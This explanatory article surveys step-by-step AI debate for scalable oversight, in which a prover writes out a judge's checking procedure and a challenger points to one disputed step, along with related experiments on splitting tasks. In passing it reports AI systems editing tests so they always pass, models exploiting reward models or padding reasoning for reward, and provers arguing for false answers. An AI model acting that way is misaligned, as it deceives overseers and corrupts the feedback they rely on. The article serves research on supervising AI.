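# Overseeing AI by having models simulate a weaker judge step by step

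## The problem and the basic protocol

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check in full. It comes up mainly in training, where developers improve language models (AI systems that read and write text) partly through human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good work from bad. AI debate is a family of proposals for cases where they can't. In its step-by-step versions, one model writes out the checks that a careful person with plenty of time would make. A second model points to a step it disputes, and a real person judges only that step.

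### Where human feedback runs out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, imagine training a language model to draft laws or long legal contracts. No program can decide whether such a document is right, because that depends on how competent human readers, and in the worst case a court, would interpret it. Small mistakes can also be expensive. The aircraft maker Lockheed Martin misplaced a comma by one decimal place in the price formula of a 1999 contract, and an executive put the cost at $70m, according to the BBC's *Comma comeuppance*.

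A trustworthy rating requires an expert to read every passage, and this produces one training label, a single verdict for the model to learn from. If a lawyer needs two days per contract and training needs 10,000 labels, one lawyer would need 20,000 working days, or about 80 years.

If the raters skim instead, the model learns to write contracts that look good when skimmed. Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who came up with the contract example, compared this to the board game Go in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A Go program trained against one fixed, weak opponent picks up habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. A rater who misses errors is like that weak opponent. Irving expects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all to rely on some form of scalable oversight, but he thinks no current method definitely works at scale.

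Work can also be hard to check for reasons other than length. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole social-science project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and build its paper on the most surprising one, which no reader would spot from the paper alone. Automatic checks can fail too. Li and colleagues note that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured programming tasks, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass.

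The contract does have one convenient feature. A person *could* check it, given enough time. The protocol depends on that.

### The protocol on ten lines of arithmetic

The judge is the person whose verdict sets the reward in training. The judge's procedure is the full set of instructions that this person would follow, with enough time, to check an answer. The prover is the model that gives the answer, and along with it the prover writes a trace: a record of every step of the judge's procedure on this question, with the result of each step. (Theory papers call the judge the verifier and the trace the transcript.)

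The challenger is a model that reads the trace and either accepts it or names one step as wrong. If it names a step, the judge looks at that step and the earlier results it uses. The challenger wins if the step is wrong, and the prover wins if it is correct. If the challenger accepts the trace, the prover's answer stands.

Take a bill for office furniture: 12 chairs at $40, 5 desks at $130 and 10 lamps at $27, with 10% off the goods, three deliveries at $30 each, and 20% tax on the lot. The prover answers $1,500 and supplies this trace:

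| Line | Step | Result ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 chairs × 40 | 480 |
| 2 | 5 desks × 130 | 650 |
| 3 | 10 lamps × 27 | 270 |
| 4 | line 1 + line 2 | 1,130 |
| 5 | line 4 + line 3 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 10% of line 5 | 140 |
| 7 | line 5 − line 6 | 1,160 |
| 8 | 3 deliveries × 30 | 90 |
| 9 | line 7 + line 8 | 1,250 |
| 10 | line 9 plus 20% tax | 1,500 |

The challenger names line 7. The judge reads line 7, looks up lines 5 and 6, works out that 1,400 − 140 is 1,260, and rules for the challenger. The judge never learns the price of a lamp or the correct total, $1,620.

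Lines 9 and 10 also contain wrong numbers, but each follows correctly from the lines it uses. A challenger that named line 9 would lose, because it has to name a line where an error enters. Every false answer has at least one such line. If every line followed correctly from its inputs, then line 1 would be right, and line 2, and so on down to the total. A prover arguing for $1,500 can move the error to another line or spread it over several, but it can't remove it.

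The challenger is also constrained, because it must commit to the location of the mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the same rule for a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Once the critic declares that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, it cannot go on to reject one statement after another.

The saving grows with the length of the trace. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for computations built from simple logic gates, the judge needs to read only the challenger's pointer, the disputed value and its two inputs. For a computation with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

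A trace for a contract would consist largely of small questions that no formula can answer, such as whether clause 14 leaves the delivery date open to two readings. These are human-judgement queries. The prover fills in the answer it predicts a person would give, and a person answers only the query that the challenger disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, the number of questions people must answer does not grow with the length of the contract. However, both models have to predict human answers well.

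### How this differs from judging two essays

If two models debated the contract by each writing a persuasive essay, and a human judge picked the better one, the judge would have to assess the whole document from two advocates' accounts of it. Training would then reward whatever persuades people.

The original 2018 debate game is already more focused than that. In Irving and colleagues' example about where to go on holiday, one model proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange narrows to a point the person judging can assess. But the game doesn't specify in advance which considerations that person should check, and they decide at the end which model gave the most true and useful information.

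With a trace, the judge's procedure sets the standard before either model begins. The prover must reproduce what the judge would have found at each step, and the models can argue only about whether it did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this to process-based feedback, which supervises how a system reaches an answer as well as the answer. Persuasion can still do harm within a single step, since a person can misjudge a small question too, but it has much less opportunity.

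The protocol only works if a procedure exists for the prover to reproduce. If no amount of careful human reading could establish that a plan is sound, there is no such procedure. The trace also has to be complete. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain that a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They reasonably call this a significant sacrifice.

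### Completeness and soundness

Such a protocol works if it has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover wins when the answer is true, whatever the challenger does. Soundness means that an honest challenger wins when the answer is false, whatever the prover does. Here, "honest" means that the model follows the strategy the protocol prescribes for it. In the furniture example, an honest prover fills in every line correctly, and an honest challenger names a line that is wrong.

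With arithmetic, both guarantees hold with certainty. Human answers vary, so in general the guarantees hold only with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write *c* for the minimum probability that the judge accepts a true answer when an honest prover defends it, and *s* for the maximum probability that the judge accepts a false answer when an honest challenger attacks it. The definition requires *c* > 1/2 > *s*. Their protocol for variable human judgement achieves *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent runs raises the honest side's chance of winning to about 98%.

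Neither guarantee covers a debate in which both models play badly. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that the approach assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. The usual reply is that the game is zero-sum (one model's gain is the other's loss), so if honest play beats every alternative, rewarding wins in training should push both models towards honest play. This is a reason to hope training will produce honest play, but it doesn't prove that it will. Irving and colleagues based the 2018 proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treated whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

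The challenger is hard to do without. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the results of enormous computations. But those theorems require a precise mathematical description of the computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that they fail in general once some steps consist of querying a black box, such as human judgement. Having two models compete is one way to restore the guarantee.

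### The 2018 result and its unlimited models

The early theory relies on the distinction between polynomial and exponential time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size *n* of the question, such as *n*² or *n*³. It takes exponential time if the number grows like 2ⁿ, doubling with each unit added to the question. At *n* = 100, a computer that does a billion steps per second finishes *n*³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. Theorists therefore use "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

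PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge restricted to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between two models that play optimally. A judge who checks one model's answer and its supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

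Counting primes illustrates how a judge can help settle a large question by checking only one small claim. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 2⁴⁰⁰. The prover states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the challenger picks that half. The prover splits it again, and the challenger picks again. After 400 halvings, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

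The judge has little work to do, but an honest prover must know the true count from the start, and the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need something like 2²⁰⁰ steps. The theorem assumes that the models have arbitrary computing power, which no trained model has. (It came with the caveat that the complexity arguments were "analogies only".) So the theorem leaves open whether any real model could carry out the honest strategy, and whether lying gets easier when both models have limits, for instance because a dishonest prover can build an argument whose error neither model can find. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues named the noise and expense of human judgement as two more gaps.

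### The work since 2018

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a fresh copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate. Independent copies have to give consistent answers, which makes a lie harder to sustain. In theory, this extended the class of problems debate can handle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP (problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time), but the proof still assumed models with unlimited computing power.

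The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate dropped that assumption for the honest side. Honest models need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, yet honest play wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The step-by-step protocol above is the simplest version with cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

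Later papers try to loosen its requirements. Prover-estimator debate (2025) avoids writing out the full trace by having the second model assign probabilities to the prover's subclaims. A corrected version appeared in July 2026, after three of its authors found an error in the main theorem. In 2026, Chen and colleagues worked out conditions under which the judge does not need a challenger, for example when a few wrong human answers would not change the result. In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced prover-estimator debate with a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds on every individual question instead of on average. They also proved that, on the problems this protocol handles, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

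## Writing the judge's procedure as separate steps

The steps for checking a furniture bill are obvious, but for a contract or a literature review, someone first has to write down what a careful person would do, in enough detail that each result follows from a few earlier ones. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sets two conditions on such a procedure: following it in full would give a safe answer, and doing so would take too much work. Debate only reduces the work, so if the procedure leads to a bad answer, a perfectly played debate will reproduce it.

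### The formal model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the judge's procedure as a computer program, M, that takes a question *x*, runs for *T* steps and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". With language models, M is a set of instructions in ordinary language, like those a law firm might give a new associate.

To make a human-judgement query, M writes a question *z* and receives a reply, O(*z*). O stands for oracle, a black box whose answers M can use but whose workings it can't inspect. O is usually a person, but the definition also covers search results, sensor readings and the output of other software.

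The trace is the string *y* = *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*_T, where *y*_t is what M writes at step *t* and the last entry is its answer. I(*t*) is the set of entries that M reads in order to produce *y*_t. In the furniture trace, I(7) = {5, 6}, because line 7 subtracts line 6 from line 5. (In the theory each entry is a single bit. In practice it would be a line or a paragraph.)

| Symbol | What the prover does | What the human judge does |
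|---|---|---|
| M | Follows all the instructions | Applies the one instruction in dispute |
| O(*z*) | Predicts the answer a person would give | Answers *z*, if the challenger disputes the prediction |
| *y* | Writes out every entry | Reads almost none of it |
| I(*t*) | Records these entries so that others can look them up | Reads them before ruling on step *t* |

I(*t*) stays small for ordinary calculation, however long the trace gets. But for a human-judgement query it has to contain the whole question, because O(*z*) depends only on *z*. The person who answers has not read the rest of the document, so if clause 14 of a contract uses the term "Delivery Date" and clause 2 defines it, M has to copy the definition into the question. Much of the work of writing M is deciding what each question must contain.

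### A review of studies on caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who wants a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies, on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives four instructions:

1. Search the literature for studies on the subject.
2. Keep only studies that (a) have no clear methodological flaws and (b) are randomised controlled trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
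3. Pool the results with a random-effects model.
4. Use meta-regression to look for reasons why the studies differ.

The instructions fit on an index card, but the trace could run to thousands of lines because the second instruction alone requires several tests of every study found.

The search is mechanical if M names the databases and the search terms. The prover writes down the search and the complete list of results, and anyone can settle a dispute by running the search again. But the instruction as worded lets the prover choose the terms, and it could pick ones that miss inconvenient studies. A practical version would fix the terms in advance.

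Instruction 2(b) mostly involves looking up facts. For each study, the prover copies the sentences that state how the researchers assigned students to groups, what they measured and for how long.

Instruction 2(a) calls for judgement. Suppose a quarter of the caffeine group in one trial dropped out before the exam. Careful reviewers would disagree about whether that is a clear flaw. The prover quotes the relevant passage and states how likely a person is to see a flaw. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the prover excludes a study and puts this probability at 3/4. The challenger objects, the question goes to human raters, and the prover wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

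The third instruction is arithmetic. In a random-effects model, the true effect of caffeine can differ from study to study, and each study's weight is 1/(*v* + *τ*²), where *v* is the study's sampling variance and *τ*² is the variance between studies. Suppose *τ*² is 0.02 and two studies remain. One found an effect of 0.3 with *v* = 0.03, so its weight is 1/0.05 = 20. The other found 0.1 with *v* = 0.08, so its weight is 10. The pooled effect is (20 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1)/30, or about 0.23. The prover writes each weight, product and sum on its own line, as in the furniture bill.

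Meta-regression is also arithmetic, but somebody has to choose which differences between studies to test, such as the dose or the exam subject. That choice is another judgement, unless M lists the differences to test.

The order of the steps also matters. The researcher can't ask whether a study is flawed until the search has found it, so they can't write all the questions in advance. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, contains a similar procedure for reviewing studies of iron supplements. If no study passes the quality checks, the next step is to relax the question and search again, so human judgements about one batch of studies determine which questions come up later.

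### When the model also proposes the plan

A researcher who can't do a task may not be able to write instructions for it either. In a second version of the caffeine example, the researcher just asks whether caffeine improves learning, and requests a plan, a step-by-step justification for it, and its execution. The plan and its justification form what theorists call a witness, *w*. M now contains only two general instructions: check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan.

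NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. In NP with an oracle, the checking procedure may also put questions to people. A yes-or-no problem belongs to this class if there is a polynomial-time procedure M such that the answer for input *x* is "yes" exactly when M(*x*, *w*) = 1 for some witness *w* of polynomial length. Here, "yes" means that a good plan exists and that a person with enough time could confirm it is good.

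MA (Merlin–Arthur) is the corresponding class for checks that involve chance, which suits human answers because they vary. If the answer is "yes", some witness passes the check with probability above 2/3, and if it is "no", every witness passes with probability below 1/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that their protocols work for both classes, with the judge doing about as much work as before. They consider the problems in these classes arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues that the plan will have the desired outcome.

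However, the theorems assume that the honest prover is given its witness, so they don't guarantee that a model can find a good plan. A failed plan also doesn't show that the answer is "no", because the prover may have planned badly. In their 2026 work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues focus on questions for which a correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check in *T* steps with human help. A prover arguing that caffeine has no benefit would then need its own plan, such as finding enough large trials to rule out a worthwhile effect.

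A plan can also be biased even when each step looks defensible. For example, a prover might include only trials that gave caffeine for six weeks because the five-week trials found no effect. To catch this, M would have to require a reason for choosing six weeks over five, so that the challenger has an entry to dispute.

### Choosing the steps

A step should be small enough for a person to judge quickly. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trained a model to score reasoning steps in several fields, labelled a step good if a reader could verify it from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference, and bad if verifying it took extensive effort. The same rule would suit a trace.

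Small steps make the trace longer, which takes the prover more time but barely affects the judge. However, judgement questions can become too small to answer. For example, nobody can tell whether a word is ambiguous without seeing its sentence.

The wording of a step matters as much as its size. *PRO-Step* (2026) compares the labels that one AI model gave to the steps of a question-answering system with those of a stronger model, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches. It was 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the step provided "new useful information". Only a tenth of the steps compared were reasoning steps, so the last figure is rough, but one would expect low agreement on such a vague question. "Does this study have a clear flaw?" may also be too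 vague. Ought's iron procedure uses narrower questions, such as whether the people in the study resemble the person asking and whether the risk of bias is below an acceptable threshold.

Each step also needs enough context that the judge doesn't misread it, but not so much that the judge is back to reading the whole document. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a format in which every step comes with its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion, which is close to what a judge would need to see in a trace.

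Designers can find some of these problems by trial and error. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (*Iterated Decomposition*, 2023) wrote a procedure for identifying which placebo a medical trial used. Their simplest version had a language model find the most relevant section of the paper and answer from it. They ran such procedures on papers with known answers, looked through the traces for the step that had failed, and split that step or gave it more context. For example, they could have the model first list every experiment in the paper and then ask whether each one used a placebo. Accuracy on new papers reached 65%, compared with 25% for a simpler baseline. But this method requires known answers, which the tasks that call for debate don't have, so designers would have to develop M on easier tasks and hope that it carries over.

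M can also include safeguards against mistaken human answers. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Irving adds that M determines when to consult people, how to train them and whether they hear counterarguments.

### Properties of a whole document

An omission doesn't appear on any line that the challenger could dispute, so M must include a line for it. For a contract, M could contain a checklist of matters the contract must settle, and the prover would write the number of the clause that settles each matter beside it. If the prover cites clause 9 for late delivery and the challenger disputes this, the judge reads clause 9.

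To claim that nothing in a 200-clause contract lets the supplier cancel, the prover writes "no" for each clause, and the challenger names a clause that does, if there is one. This check will miss a power to cancel that comes from two clauses read together. To find contradictions between clauses, M can compare every pair. A person would need months to compare all 19,900 pairs at two minutes each, but the judge reads only one. The debate won't reveal anything missing from the checklist itself.

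Tone is harder to assess in separate steps. One option is to summarise short sections and then summarise the summaries, a method Reppert and colleagues describe for books and articles. A judge can then compare each summary with the passages it condenses.

Another option is to break quality into separate criteria. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) ties each criterion to the reasoning step it concerns, and *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step of a medical argument only on the criteria relevant there. For tone, M might check whether each paragraph could offend the recipient. But a letter can be polite in every paragraph and cold as a whole, and a summary can leave out the offensive phrase. Experiments would have to show how much of a careful reader's judgement this kind of splitting preserves.

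### Comparison with rewarding reasoning steps

Unlike process-based feedback, outcome-based feedback rewards a model only for its final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school maths. A model trained to imitate full worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and one trained on final answers alone got 23.5% wrong. But among solutions with correct final answers, 11.4% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the second's. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks. The percentages for wrong steps are imprecise because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

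In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and training used only the labels up to the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues trained one scoring model on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 100 attempts per question on recent science and maths exams. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers, though their training sets also differed.

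Lightman and colleagues point out that when the final answer is hard to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. Their raters had to find it themselves, but in a debate the challenger does this, so people rule on at most one step per solution. For 75,000 solutions, that would be at most 75,000 rulings instead of 800,000, if one person's ruling is enough to settle a step. The saving would be much larger for long documents, which have more steps. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that solutions in two standard test sets average only 7.1 and 13.4 steps.

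Since human labels are expensive, developers usually train a process reward model to imitate the raters and score the steps during training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased or badly calibrated, and that the model in training can learn to exploit them. Zheng and colleagues worry about models that pad their reasoning with empty steps to collect reward, but they infer this from large variation in step length, which is indirect evidence. Padding should not help a prover, because M fixes the steps and the reward depends on the verdict. The challenger is also a fallible model, but a person rules on each step it disputes.

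The two approaches also use written steps for different purposes. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer. This is a serious problem for supervising how the model thinks, but it matters less for a trace, which records what the judge's procedure would find. The prover may reach its answer in any way, as long as the answer passes the judge's checks.

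Where a program can check final answers, supervising steps may not be worth the effort. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek credited its reasoning model's success to hard questions and a reliable automatic checker rather than large-scale human labelling. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of a wide range of step rewards helped. But DeepSeek also expected slower progress on tasks without a reliable checker, which are the tasks debate is meant for.

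### Answers without a readable trace

The method's main limit is that it covers only answers that a person could have verified by reading the whole trace, however long that took. A trace with 100,000 questions would still qualify, though one reader spending two minutes on each question would need more than 400 working days.

This method works only if the trace exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable AI system might reach its answer by a fast computation that no argument of manageable length could justify to a human reader. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. Developers can train a system to produce good layouts by measuring power use and chip area, whereas judging the design steps would take detailed expert knowledge. If no expert can explain why a layout is good, M can at best include an instruction to measure it, with the measurement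 serving as the oracle. If a policy's effects will take 30 years to appear, they can't be measured in time to judge it.

The original 2018 game doesn't have this limit, but its honest player may need unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate protocol could keep honest play efficient without requiring a human-readable trace.

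## Experiments on judging and solving tasks in small pieces

In the step-by-step protocol, only the models read the whole trace. The judge has to rule correctly on one entry after seeing just that entry and the few it depends on. An honest prover has to fill in thousands of entries without a mistake. It isn't obvious that people or models can do either. Since 2018, researchers have had people and models do large tasks in small pieces, usually for reasons other than debate, and some of the results are relevant to this question.

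### Amplification and the factored cognition hypothesis

Amplification means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to helpers or copies of a model, and combining the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. One person's snap judgement may be poor, and it takes years to see how well a design works. So the person asks copies of a model narrower questions, such as what each design would cost to build and which passengers it would serve badly. The copies can split these questions again. The person then weighs the answers, making value judgements such as how much risk to accept.

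The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do complex intellectual work in general by splitting it into pieces that someone can complete without knowing the larger task. According to its weak form, every question with a correct answer has a tree of subquestions that a person could check. They could verify the answers at the bottom directly, and each answer higher up by assuming that the answers just below it are right. The strong form adds that a person could also find this tree.

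Amplification needs the strong form, because a person splits the task. Debate needs only the weak form, because the models find the tree and the person checks only part of it. The step-by-step protocol's requirements depend on who plans the work. A judge who writes detailed instructions, as in the caffeine review, must know how to split the task. If the prover supplies the plan and its justification, it is enough that a checkable plan exists.

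Even the weak form is false if taken literally, because no set of subquestions will establish how many fish were in the North Sea at noon on some day in 1850. The practical questions are which tasks people can split and how much gets lost when they do.

### Training a model on answers built from its own

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from amplification at all. They call the person H and the model X, and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for H working with several copies of X. Their training loop runs four processes at once:

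1. H answers questions with X's help. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these H gives a final answer. The system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those final answers directly, without splitting the question.

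At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy H's answers. H can then use X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those solutions too.

One of the five tasks used a permutation σ of 64 items, a rule that sends each item to a position. For example, to find where item *x* ends up after 13 applications of σ, H asks where *x* is after six applications, asks where that item is after six more, and looks up the last application. Another task was to find the distance between two points in a 64-point network.

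X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, because splitting these questions is much easier to learn than answering them.

However, H was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments do show that a model can learn to answer questions without anyone supplying the full answers, if the splitting is sound. No copy of X tried to mislead H, and the researchers could compute every correct answer to measure X's performance.

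Training also discards the tree of smaller tasks. The trained X answers in one go, perhaps by a quite different method, so there are no intermediate steps for a challenger to dispute, whereas debate with a trace keeps the steps.

Splitting a task can also multiply errors, because a single wrong step can spoil the result. In EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic expressions in steps. It got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. It did worse at every depth when it answered directly, getting 15%, 4% and 2%.

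### Passing a problem from person to person

In late 2018, Ought tried splitting real tasks among people in seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A participant saw one small workspace, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer its question or write subquestions for others.

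According to Ought (2018), questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The groups finished only a few, but Ought was confident they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the time limit made the work needlessly frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters each participant could read and write. The extra hours matter less in debate, where models do most of the work, but they suggest how much longer a trace might be than a person's own notes.

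In a second set of trials, programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with code. Each volunteer had ten minutes before handing their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the work. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

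These numbers probably understate how well splitting works. The volunteers spread themselves across many puzzles, and only 25 had chains of more than five people. Ought also noted that some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so it couldn't tell which failures came from the relay.

One participant described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the full ten minutes reading it. The same person made the most progress when someone had left a job that made sense without the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Fixing a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

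The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a bug in a single line. Each player could look at the line, but none found the mistake in ten minutes. In a debate, a challenger could take as long as it needed to find the line, and the judge would only have to confirm the error. The relay therefore tested something harder than the judge's job, and it didn't test whether a player would have recognised the bug if someone had pointed to it.

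### Judging one step of an argument about a film

Ought's next experiment was much closer to the judge's job. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

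Each judge saw only one step, not the full review. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and were told to assume the subclaims were true. All the judges gave the probability that the claim they were judging was true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought decided whether a step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of the step's ratings with a threshold. The table gives results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data.

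| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Seeing the arguments helped, but the gap between the last two rows is too small to show that adding a layer of subclaims improved accuracy. The result also depends heavily on the settings. At two other settings that Ought reports for the full trees, accuracy was 59% and 55%, barely better than the 51% from rejecting every claim.

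Since one bad step is enough to reject a whole claim, this scoring resembles a debate in which the challenger always picks the step that judges will trust least. In the last row, few false claims are accepted, but 14 of the 24 true claims are rejected. In the protocol's terms, completeness fails because an honest prover would lose more than half the time. A more lenient setting accepted half of the true claims, but only about 60% of the claims it accepted were true.

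Most false acceptances at that lenient setting involved missing evidence that judges overlooked, or steps that were too complex. One such claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. The full review made it fairly clear that they were immature adults, since one had graduated from college, but the clues were scattered and the rebuttal had to fit into 200 characters.

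In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. The second expert couldn't explain this gap because rebuttals could contain only quotations. The basic protocol has the same weakness, since its challenger only names a step. Irving's suggestion of including counterarguments in the judge's procedure would help.

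True claims failed for other reasons. In eight of twelve cases, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially. In six, the evidence was hard to fit into a few quotations, as when a paragraph is clearly favourable overall but no single sentence praises the film.

The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and their average rating for most false claims was above 50%. Better instructions might reduce both problems. Ought staff knew the experiment's purpose when they wrote the claims, and they chose claims that suited small trees, so harder claims might produce worse results.

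Unlike most work on splitting tasks, this experiment included people arguing for false answers. But they had not been trained over thousands of rounds to win, as a prover would be, and a trained prover might become much better at finding misleading quotations. An expert who could read the review in a few minutes also supplied the correct answer for each claim. No such check is available for the tasks that debate is meant for.

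### Summarising a book from summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI split up a task that takes people many hours. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. It also received earlier summaries from the same level as context for later sections.

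Human raters wrote or compared summaries of one piece at a time without reading the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that labels from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much each, and scalable oversight aims for this kind of saving.

For each of 40 popular books from 2020, two people read the book and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, as some human summaries did. But its summaries were much worse than the human ones on average, and they often read like lists of events.

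Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries of individual pieces. Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so they couldn't detect errors carried over from earlier summaries. A summary could be faithful to its inputs and still be wrong about the book, like lines 9 and 10 of the furniture trace. But the book project had no challenger to trace the error back to its source.

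A challenger would not have fixed every mistake. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a request for "her hand in marriage". A challenger that had read the chapter could dispute this, but a judge who saw only the passage might well find the summary reasonable and rule for the prover. To prevent this, the judge's procedure would have to include the passage's context as well as the passage itself.

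Other information is harder to attach to a step. Wu and colleagues point out that resentment between characters may build up through details each too minor for a chapter summary, and that a mystery novel may reveal the importance of an early detail only much later. The procedure could account for the resentment by tracking each relationship through the book, but someone would have to anticipate that relationships matter.

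The experiment is good evidence that people can give useful feedback on parts of a task they have not seen in full. No model tried to mislead the raters with a false summary, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would do in that case.

### A million steps without an error

An honest prover that understands the task well can still lose because of occasional mistakes. If it makes one mistake per thousand entries, a trace of 10,000 entries will contain about ten false ones, and a challenger that finds one can defeat a true answer. Errors that would barely affect an ordinary test score could therefore undermine completeness.

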